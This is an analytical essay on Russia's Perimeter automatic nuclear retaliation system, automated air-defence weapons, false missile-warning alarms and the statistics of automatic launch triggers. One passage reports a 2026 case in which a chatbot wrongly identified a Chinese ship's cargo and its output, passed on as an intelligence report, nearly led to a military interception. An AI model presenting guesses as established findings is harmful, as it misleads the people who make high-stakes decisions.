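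Designers also considered a timer. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises a passage in Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces that describes this version. Once the system was activated, the command missiles would launch unless a stop order arrived within a set period. The planners abandoned the idea because they might not have been able to stop the launch. A broken radio link could have started a war even if no explosion had occurred.

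### Perimeter and the five decision points

The table compares the version with officers in the reserve post, which is the likeliest, with the automatic mode that Belyakov wanted.

| Decision point | Officers in the reserve post | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the trigger conditions? | Military planners and designers | Military planners and designers, as sensor thresholds and rules |
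| Who approves them? | Presumably the national leaders, though no public record shows what they saw | Presumably the national leaders |
| Who activates the system? | National leaders, through the preliminary command, normally after a missile warning | National leaders, at the start of a crisis |
| Who judges that the conditions hold? | The officers, using instruments and the loss of contact | Nobody; equipment checks the conditions |
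| Who can still stop a launch? | The officers, by giving no order, or the leaders if contact survives | The leaders, if contact survives and they can cancel the activation |

The sources disagree about who could activate Perimeter. Blair says the General Staff sends the activating message, while Podvig insists that the national leaders must authorise the preliminary command. If Blair is right, generals could have activated the system without a politician's agreement. But the two accounts may describe different stages of the same process, with the leaders authorising a message that the General Staff then transmits.

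With officers in the post, Perimeter pre-delegates launch authority to people, supported by machines that detect the attack and carry out the order. Blair compared it with the American arrangements, which had "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". But American commanders could expect missile crews to check their orders, whereas officers in the Soviet post would have been the last people able to prevent a launch.

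### The case for being able to wait

A leader who receives a doubtful warning can activate Perimeter and wait to see whether the warning is real, knowing that retaliation will follow even if he dies. Barrett, drawing on Blair, Hoffman and Thompson, suggests that the system's most important audience was Russian. It was supposed to make the generals confident enough in retaliation to accept it instead of striking first or launching on warning.

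Suppose that in a crisis, leaders without a system like Perimeter would launch in response to one false warning in 10, while leaders with one would launch in response to only one in 100 and would otherwise activate the system and wait. The system then prevents more mistaken launches than it causes if it launches wrongly in fewer than about 9% of the cases in which they wait. That should be easy to achieve, since a false missile warning does not produce nuclear explosions. But if leaders would have waited even without the system, it prevents no mistaken launches and can only cause them.

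Soviet leaders might have waited even without Perimeter. Long before it existed, they had adopted a strategy of riding out an attack before retaliating. Podvig argues that they felt no pressure to launch their missiles before losing them, because they needed only a small part of the force to survive. One Soviet document assumed that about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But the surviving missiles would need a launch order, and the generals would have found waiting much less acceptable if nobody could send one. Perimeter probably did more to keep that strategy workable than to prevent a launch on warning.

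No published source describes a crisis in which Soviet or Russian leaders activated the system and then waited, so the argument is plausible but untested.

### Whether it needs a machine

Leaders can wait to order retaliation if the order can still go out after they are killed. Deep bunkers, several radio channels and the command missiles all help ensure this, and they work just as well with officers in the reserve post. Removing the officers helps only if they might die, refuse or take too long. A bunker built to survive a nuclear strike makes their deaths less likely, and Soviet leaders who worried about refusal or delay could choose the officers carefully.

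The officers' contribution is harder to establish. Barrett imagines a standoff between Russia and NATO in which leaders have activated the system and cyberattacks are disrupting communications. Terrorists set off a nuclear bomb near Washington and then another near Moscow. The official in the bunker feels the blast, sees that his instruments have registered a nuclear explosion and cannot reach headquarters. He does not know about the Washington bomb. His console shows that every condition for a launch has been met, and he has an hour to decide.

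A machine in automatic mode would attack the United States at once. The official might do the same, but he could use the hour to try other communication lines, or notice that an American attack would be unlikely to begin with a single explosion. He has this advantage only if he has time and a source of information besides the console.

### Activation and secrecy

Activating the system late limits the time it has to launch by mistake. In the normal Soviet sequence, leaders would send the preliminary command only after a missile warning, so the reserve post would hold launch authority for minutes or hours. But a stealthy attack might kill the leaders before they could send the command, leaving the post without authority to act. Belyakov's proposal to activate the system at the start of a crisis would have removed that weakness, but a crisis can last for weeks, and during that time an accident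 or a terrorist bomb could meet the conditions for launch.

American officials who detected early activation, perhaps along with other preparations, could also have taken it for the beginning of a Soviet attack. Explaining it to them might not have helped, because they might have read an announcement of automatic retaliation as a threat or as cover for an attack. Podvig points out that Americans were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and that they had interpreted its new missiles of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability.

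The Soviet Union never made such an announcement. Podvig finds that it did not try to explain even the basic principles of its command system to the United States. According to the American public broadcaster KPBS (2009), Perimeter became widely known only in September 2009, when two books and an article in Wired magazine described it. Thompson asked James Woolsey, who ran the CIA when Blair's article appeared, about the device. Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

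A 2007 essay in Slate made the same objection as the film *Dr. Strangelove*, that a secret doomsday machine can retaliate but cannot deter. The objection holds for an American planner who had never heard of Perimeter and might have recommended a decapitation strike that would have triggered it. But Perimeter could also reassure Soviet leaders, even if only they knew about it. If reassurance was the main aim, secrecy made sense, and it also kept the Americans from looking for ways to disable the system.

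### Other ways to gain time

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice-chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, has proposed that the United States replace launch under attack with "decide under attack". The president would decide on a response while the missiles were in flight, but American forces would not carry it out until the attack had proved real. Like the Soviet preliminary command, this would let a leader act on a warning without starting a war. The president would respond to a particular warning, knowing the current situation, whereas leaders who activated Belyakov's system would commit themselves before any warning arrived.

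The policy would mean losing silo missiles on the ground, so it suits a country that can retaliate without them. Somebody would also have to survive to confirm the attack and pass on the order. That person would hold limited delegated authority, covering only the attack the president had just considered.

Governments can also make false warnings rarer or easier to reject. When Barrett was writing, Russia had only one working early-warning satellite. He suggested that the United States consider reopening talks on a joint warning centre, or even letting Russia put launch sensors on or near American missile silos so that Russian officers could check whether the missiles had left. The sensors would not help them check for an attack from submarines, and installing them would require far more trust than the two governments have now.

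Mobile missiles, airborne command posts and spare communications links let a country retaliate after losing much of its force. They are expensive, but no one has to write trigger conditions for them. The Soviet Union built all three alongside Perimeter, and Podvig describes the command missiles as only one of many channels for a launch order, so it is difficult to credit Perimeter alone with whatever patience Soviet leaders had.

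### What Russians have said since

In December 2011, General Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He described it as a way to reach launchers when other links had failed.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and now deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, brought up Perimeter in a quarrel with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025. Medvedev called Trump's shortened deadline for a ceasefire in Ukraine a step towards war (Axios, *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*, 2025). On 31 July, after Trump mocked the "dead economies" of Russia and India, Medvedev alluded on Telegram to the "fabled 'Dead Hand'", Perimeter's nickname (The Moscow Times, 2025).

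The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" because of Medvedev's remarks. He did not say which remark had provoked him, or whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons. Analysts told Reuters that he had escalated the rhetoric but not necessarily the military situation, since American submarines already on patrol could strike Russia (*Trump orders nuclear submarines moved after Russian 'provocative statements'*, 2025). The Kremlin played down the move and called for restraint in nuclear rhetoric (Shelton, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*, 2025). Lavikainen, in a comment for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, thought the strong American reply useful for deterring Russian nuclear threats (*US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, 2025). Medvedev's remark showed that a senior Russian could use the system's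 reputation to threaten people, though it revealed nothing about how the system works.

In September 2026, The Sunday Times, the Danish group Danwatch and the Dossier Center reported that Russia had greatly expanded a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. They had examined about 2.5 million Russian documents and public records. According to The Insider, they counted about 20,000 tonnes of steel and at least 24 underground chambers, among other things. Work had been especially heavy since 2018. The Sunday Times acknowledged that it could not confirm what some parts of the site were for, according to the Russian news site BFM.ru (2026). BFM.ru also quoted the academician Alexander Arbatov, who dismissed foreign reports about the system as mostly conjecture.

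The investigators wrote of a "revival" of the Dead Hand. Podvig rejects this, because Russia had never switched the system off. A poster found by the Dossier Center dates the start of construction at the mountain to 1982 and gives no sign that the site ever closed. Russian media carried both accounts. Yesina (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, repeated the foreign report that Russia had modernised Perimeter. Belkin (2026), for the state broadcaster's Vesti site, quoted the political philosopher Alexander Kazakov as saying that it had always worked around the clock. Neither article cited an official. Kazakov's description does not establish that the reserve post always has authority to launch, since communications equipment can run all the time even when no preliminary command has been given.

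Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the 2000s to work on its modernisation, wrote in a veterans' newspaper that the system could now carry out retaliation in both an "automated" and an "automatic" mode. Khodorkovsky explains that in the automated mode a person makes the final decision, while in the automatic mode the sequence can go ahead without a final human decision, once leaders have activated it and the conditions hold. Khalin was writing publicly about his own work, so his claim deserves weight as evidence of what the equipment can do, but it is not evidence that Russian leaders have ever chosen the automatic mode or plan to.

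Podvig thinks the distinction matters less than it seems. If an officer deep in a mountain turns a key whenever a red light comes on, wiring the light directly to the key changes little. Yet he recounts an incident, which Khodorkovsky dates to the 1970s, in which the Rocket Forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the error, whereas a circuit would have carried out the command in every division. There had been no explosions, so doubting the command was easier for those officers than it would be for somebody in a reserve post after a blast.

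Podvig is more worried about automation at an earlier stage, when computers assess the warning data and leaders may simply accept the result in deciding whether to send the preliminary command. Under the Soviet procedure, a mistake at that stage would not cause a launch unless explosions confirmed the attack. Russia's published doctrine has since become less reassuring. Since 2020 it has said that Russia might use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against itself or its allies, and a 2024 revision added a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that these passages are partly meant to keep attackers uncertain, and that Russia still waits for explosions before launching.

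## Weapons already authorised to fire automatically

Perimeter may have an automatic mode, but there is no public record of anyone using it, and no machine is known to have fired a nuclear weapon without a person ordering the launch. Armed forces have much more experience with automatic firing of conventional weapons. For decades, they have let ships' guns and missile batteries shoot at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot.

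### Why defence came first

Militaries let some weapons fire automatically mainly for speed. An anti-ship missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away will hit the ship in about 83 seconds. In that time the crew must detect it, identify it and fire, preferably early enough to try again if they miss. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, can do all of this by itself once a crew switches it to automatic mode.

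The task is also narrow. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at a missile's speed, so a rule based on speed, height and direction can identify most missiles. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based automation often improves reliability in predictable settings, citing airline autopilots and nuclear power plants. The aim is defensive, and an interceptor fired at a false radar track usually destroys nothing, though one fired at a friendly aircraft can kill its crew.

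Holding fire can also get people killed. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. According to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), the drone arrived while a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that combines a radar, missile launchers and a control station. Its crew can choose to approve each launch or let the computer fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed that eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None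 of the missiles caused damage or deaths, although they were slower than some that Patriot might have faced.

Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Tornado carried an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device, which answers coded radio signals to show that an aircraft is friendly. Ground crew had checked it before take-off, but it had developed a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Those criteria were designed to cover many such missiles from around the world.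 The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no answer. Their equipment could check the encrypted code, but nobody had loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

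The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters. People still decided to fire. The battery's communications equipment was on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The crew followed their rules of engagement. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

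If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a missile, it might have destroyed their radar and killed them while they waited. They faced a small version of the always/never dilemma. Requiring a person to approve the launch did not resolve it, because that person had little evidence besides the computer's classification.

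On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reported. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, and its public summary does not describe the launch. Paul Scharre writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and that the system fired when headquarters told the crew to make the launchers ready. In his account, the officers who activated the weapon did not realise that they were also deciding to fire it.

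In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter but did not fire at it, and the fighter bombed a radar in response to the tracking, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

### How rare mistakes add up

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the month the board studied, and two were mistakenly shot down, an error rate of about one in 20,000 flights. But the board describes only eleven engagements in all, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so about 18% of them were mistakes. When real targets are rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of the shots wrong. The problem would be more extreme for a machine watching for a nuclear attack, which might run for decades without a single real target.

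The board called Patriot's operating procedure "largely automatic", which it thought would suit a heavy missile attack but had worked poorly with many friendly aircraft in the sky. It recommended giving crews more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air-defence systems. British reviewers recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

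Some of the trouble was known before the war. The encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises, but the armed forces had not fixed it when the war began. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will and the money to do so.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking with missile control. Unlike Patriot's computer in 2003, Aegis had mostly recorded the aircraft correctly, but people misread or misreported the data.

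The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. A US Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later compared their reports with the ship's data tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had reported a military code, and some had told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The operator who reported the military code had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it may have picked up another aircraft.

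The design of the displays made the mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from a smaller display and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers ordered the launch less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, had watched the same aircraft and concluded that it was no danger.

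The case is good evidence that people under attack may see what they expect to see, but weaker evidence that a machine with authority to fire would have done better. Software that checked whether the airliner was climbing and which transponder code it was sending might have held fire. But Patriot's software also checked flight path and IFF, and a broken transponder on a descending aircraft was enough to make it misidentify the plane. Carlson's judgement suggests that another remedy is to have a second crew that is not under fire assess the same data.

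### Nuclear weapons in air and missile defence

The United States once used computers to guide nuclear weapons in air defence. The BOMARC, a pilotless interceptor that entered service in 1959, could carry a nuclear warhead. A computer network called SAGE combined radar reports, calculated where the interceptor should meet a bomber, and steered it there by radio until its own radar took over. An operator still had to commit the interceptor to launch, and Eisenhower's advance authorisation gave officers the right to use the warhead.

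Defence against ballistic missiles left people even less to do. In 1975 the US Army put the Safeguard system into operation in North Dakota to protect nearby missile silos. Its short-range interceptor, Sprint, was designed to destroy a warhead with a nuclear explosion in the last seconds of its fall. People had to release the nuclear weapons for use, but computers then had to pick out the warheads, assign interceptors to them and guide each one, because people could not have done so in time. The day after Safeguard became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to close it. The Army shut down most of it within months, so nobody learned how it would have behaved over years of service.

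The Soviet Union built nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow. If one had exploded over Soviet territory, it would have produced some of the same signals as an enemy warhead. Designers of an automatic retaliation system would have had to prevent such explosions from helping to trigger a nuclear strike.

### Firing without the president

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to look for ways to counter nuclear missiles, and the Department of Defense responded with *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). One idea was to attack Soviet missiles from space while their engines were still burning, before they released their warheads. The engines burned for about five minutes at most, and part of that time would pass before anyone had confirmed the launch.

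In April 1984, officials acknowledged to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there might not be time to ask the president, and that a computer might have to decide to fire. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he would be left out of the decision. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, said that he himself had not.

The significance of automatic firing depended on the weapon. A non-nuclear interceptor that wrongly destroyed a Soviet space rocket would have caused a serious crisis but would not have been a nuclear attack. Scientists were also working on an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Letting a computer fire that laser would have pre-delegated nuclear use to a machine, even if the purpose was defensive. Soviet leaders might also have seen any sudden attack on their satellites or rockets as the start of a first strike.

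Golden Dome, the missile shield that the American government ordered in January 2025, raises the same question again. It is meant to include non-nuclear interceptors in orbit, and twelve companies have agreements to prototype them by 2028. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), its purposes include defence against a decapitation strike. If the shield worked, leaders would have less reason to give anyone else launch authority in advance.

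General Michael Guetlein, who manages the Golden Dome programme, said in September 2026 that its command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerated. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for artificial intelligence in the programme. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests concentrated on the command software and new links between sensors and weapons.

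Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme and accept that nobody could approve each shot in a large attack. Hundreds of missiles might rise at once, and each orbiting interceptor could reach a missile only from the right part of its orbit and only while the missile's engine burned. They object that Guetlein's description does not specify who decides that the threat has accelerated, which targets the system may attack without approval, or what it should do with a track that could be either a launch or debris. An enemy might also learn what causes the system to become more automated and exploit it. Gopalaswamy and Dant want written rules on activation and trigger conditions before the first interceptor is deployed, but they found no contract award for writing or testing such rules.

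### The false report about a Chinese ship

An AI system that only gives advice can also bring armed forces close to a fight. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. That September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the military had planned to intercept the ship.

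Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) gives more details from CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to examine the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

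CNN relied on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war", but nobody can know whether China would have fought over the ship.

People remained in charge throughout and stopped the operation, but they nearly missed the error, partly because a chatbot's guess had reached them as an ordinary report. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may have contributed, though officials might also have trusted a false report written by a person. They caught the error because they had time to investigate before anyone boarded. They would not have had that time if the chatbot's conclusion had triggered an attack directly.

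### What testing can establish

Defensive weapons fire often enough for people to find their flaws. Crews can shoot at target drones, and testers can feed a Patriot battalion simulated attacks that include friendly aircraft. Real wars then expose what the tests left out, as the invasion of Iraq did, and engineers can change the software before the next war. Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's public warning system as a model for Golden Dome. In that system, a radar detection can trigger an alert within seconds without human involvement, under rules that Israel wrote in advance and has tested against thousands of real launches. A false alert sends people to shelters unnecessarily, but that harm is tolerable given what can be learned from the error.

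A retaliation system cannot build up a record like that. Suppose its chance of launching by mistake in any one crisis is *p*, and that crises are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through *n* crises without a mistaken launch is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To be 95% confident from experience alone that an automatic nuclear launch system has less than a one in 1,000 chance of making a mistake in a crisis, its owners would need to see it get through about 3,000 crises without one. No country has had anywhere near that many nuclear crises, and a single mistake could be catastrophic for everyone.

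Engineers could still learn a good deal without risking a launch by connecting the machine to real sensors but not to missiles, leaving it running for years and counting how often it would have fired. This would reveal many ordinary faults, such as a threshold that lightning or an earthquake could cross. It would reveal much less about how the machine would behave in a war, with bombs destroying sensors, communications failing and an enemy trying to deceive the system. Years of tests and exercises with Patriot had not exposed the combination of factors that killed the Tornado's crew.

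We can therefore learn more about nuclear launch from the failures in air defence than from the successes. Criteria drawn too broadly, a missing code or a misunderstood order to activate could cause a retaliation system to fail, as they did with Patriot. Patriot's success against nine Iraqi missiles shows that a machine can perform a narrow, well-rehearsed task, but nobody has ever carried out retaliation after a nuclear attack.

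Speed is a weaker reason to automate nuclear retaliation than to automate missile defence. An interceptor that fires a minute late is useless, but a submarine can retaliate hours or days after an attack if it receives an order.

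## False alarms and the risk of an automatic trigger

Missile warning systems have wrongly indicated a nuclear attack many times. In October 1960, for example, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. There is no public record of a false alarm reaching a machine that had authority to launch, but the details of each alarm indicate roughly what such a machine would have done.

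### American alarms, 1979–80

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the alarms, describes how American officers in those years dealt with a warning in up to three stages. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared their data. If the head of NORAD thought the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, who could order protective steps. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but there had never been one.

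On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that attack-simulation software, which NORAD used to test its computers, had somehow passed into the live display, correcting newspaper reports that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* records that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to decide that no attack was under way. Satellite data had not confirmed any missiles.

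Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. But according to a declassified official memorandum published by the National Security Archive, no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The memorandum is better evidence because it was an internal account of the response.

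Robert Gates, a former White House aide, later wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three that morning and came within a minute of calling the president. Gates may have confused two alarms. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon woke William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, because a radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a submarine missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom told Brzezinski the call was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

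The next serious alarm came from a faulty computer chip. At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. A declassified memorandum in the National Security Archive shows that in less than two minutes they had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

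Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD constantly tested its communications lines by sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, had replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display showing what it was sending. On 6 June, engineers deliberately reproduced the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again.

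Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack. People were carrying out an automatic rule, and false data triggered it twice in four days. Starting the bombers' engines is easy to reverse, so the rule did little harm. Afterwards, the command told the officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data before alerting the bombers. During the 3 June alarm, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

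Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the country come close to starting a nuclear war. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements may be right, since bombers could have taken off too early without anyone approaching a decision to launch missiles. The senators worried instead about whether officers busy tracing false data could have dealt with a real attack that came just after.

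### Soviet and Russian alarms

Podvig describes an alarm on 13 January 1978 at a Soviet radar site in the Far East. The unit's commander was demonstrating the system to a senior Communist Party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, presumably after learning where the data came from. In March 1979 a Soviet system treated a stored American missile trajectory, used for calibration, as a real one.

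The best-known Soviet false alarm occurred on the night of 26 September 1983, in a satellite system that had formally entered service nine months earlier. Its computer signaled a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But operators could also view the satellite's picture, and it did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, that a real one would involve more than a few missiles, and that the system was still unreliable. A commission later found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

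Podvig thinks a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" whatever Petrov did, although the familiar account credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Petrov could not order a launch, and the computer's alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically. The General Staff received alarms fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was ready to believe this one. If they had believed it, they could only have sent the preliminary command, which would not have launched anything. Podvig accepts that Petrov's report helped his superiors reach the right conclusion.

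Podvig's argument relies partly on a lack of evidence, and he calls the Soviet record fragmentary. But the 1978 and 1979 alarms support him, since neither led anyone to activate the launch procedure. Whether or not Podvig is right, Petrov's reasons bear on automation, because two of them concerned how a war would start, which the satellite's software did not assess.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 involved a real rocket, a Black Brant XII that Norwegian scientists launched towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than anything launched from that site before, and a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear suitcase to talk to military leaders. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested and knowledgeable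 source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after the launch. It is unclear who decided that the rocket was harmless.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent a mistaken order to about thirty Soviet command centres, and only one missile division obeyed it. Podvig's source calls it a preliminary command, but Podvig explains that it only raised readiness and did not open the channels for a launch.

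### What a machine would have done

The table compares three simple rules for an active machine that nobody could stop in time. The results are reconstructions because they depend on details engineers would have had to choose.

| Alarm | Launch when the warning computer reports an attack | Launch when satellites and radars both detect missiles | Launch only after nuclear explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
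| Training data, January 1978 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| Test data, November 1979 | Launch | No launch if the machine reads the sensors directly | No launch, unless the test data included explosions |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| Satellite alarm, September 1983 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Launch, if one rocket is enough | No launch, unless a satellite also detected the rocket | No launch |

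These cases are a strong argument against a machine that acts on a warning alone, but a much weaker one against a machine that waits for explosions, as Soviet procedure required and most accounts of Perimeter describe.

### How many alarms there were

Reports that American warning systems produced thousands of false alarms count very different events together. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and another 2,159 in the first half of 1980. They held these because sensors had picked up a harmless source of heat or because technicians had moved or adjusted the sensors. Officers held only 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, to assess a possible threat to North America.

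*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives yearly totals of American alarms for 1977 to 1983, which range from 43 to 255 and add up to 999. One of the totals is 78, the senators' figure for 1979, so the totals evidently count possible threats and leave out the routine conferences.

Threat assessment conferences were much rarer. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) puts them at either none or two a year, and their main paper's figures imply six in those seven years. The count depends on definitions. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) includes the repeat of the chip fault on 6 June 1980, while the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from that day, says officers contained it at a lower level. Another conference took place in March 1980, after the Soviet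 Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands during training and one seemed at first as if it might be heading for the United States.

### Why most alarms would be false

Six serious alarms in seven years is close to one a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is one serious false alarm a year and a real attack once in 1,000 years. Then only about 0.1% of alarms would be real, and a machine that launched on every alarm would start a war by mistake about once a year.

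Now add a check that rejects 99% of false alarms and passes 95% of real ones. The machine then launches by mistake once in 100 years, a hundredfold improvement. It also correctly identifies a real attack about once in 1,050 years. Of the alarms that pass the check, about 9% are real:

0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.01) ≈ 0.087

More than nine in ten launches would therefore be mistakes, even though the check is right at least 95% of the time. The check would have to reject about 99.9% of false alarms for an alarm that passed it to be as likely real as false.

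Leaders could reduce the danger by activating the machine for only ten days a year, during the worst crises. If false alarms are spread evenly over the year, the machine would receive one about every 36 years, even without the check. If real attacks come only during those crises, about 78% of the alarms that passed the check would be genuine, instead of 9%.

But false alarms may cluster in crises, when armies move more forces and officers may accept weaker evidence. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence could already point to war, so one faulty sensor might be enough to reach that level of confidence. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, and was prepared to treat an unexplained outage during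 a crisis as a sign of attack.

If false alarms were ten times as common on crisis days, an active machine would face about 0.27 false alarms a year rather than 0.03. Only about a quarter of the alarms that passed the check would then be real. Nobody knows how strongly false alarms cluster in crises, because no American-Soviet crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis has happened since these warning systems came into use.

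### Adding a second condition

A machine can make fewer mistaken launches by requiring a second kind of evidence, such as signs of a nuclear explosion. Suppose it launches only if its instruments register an explosion within an hour after a missile warning. If false missile warnings happen once a year, false explosion readings happen once in ten years, and the two kinds of error are independent, a mistaken launch would happen about once in 88,000 years.

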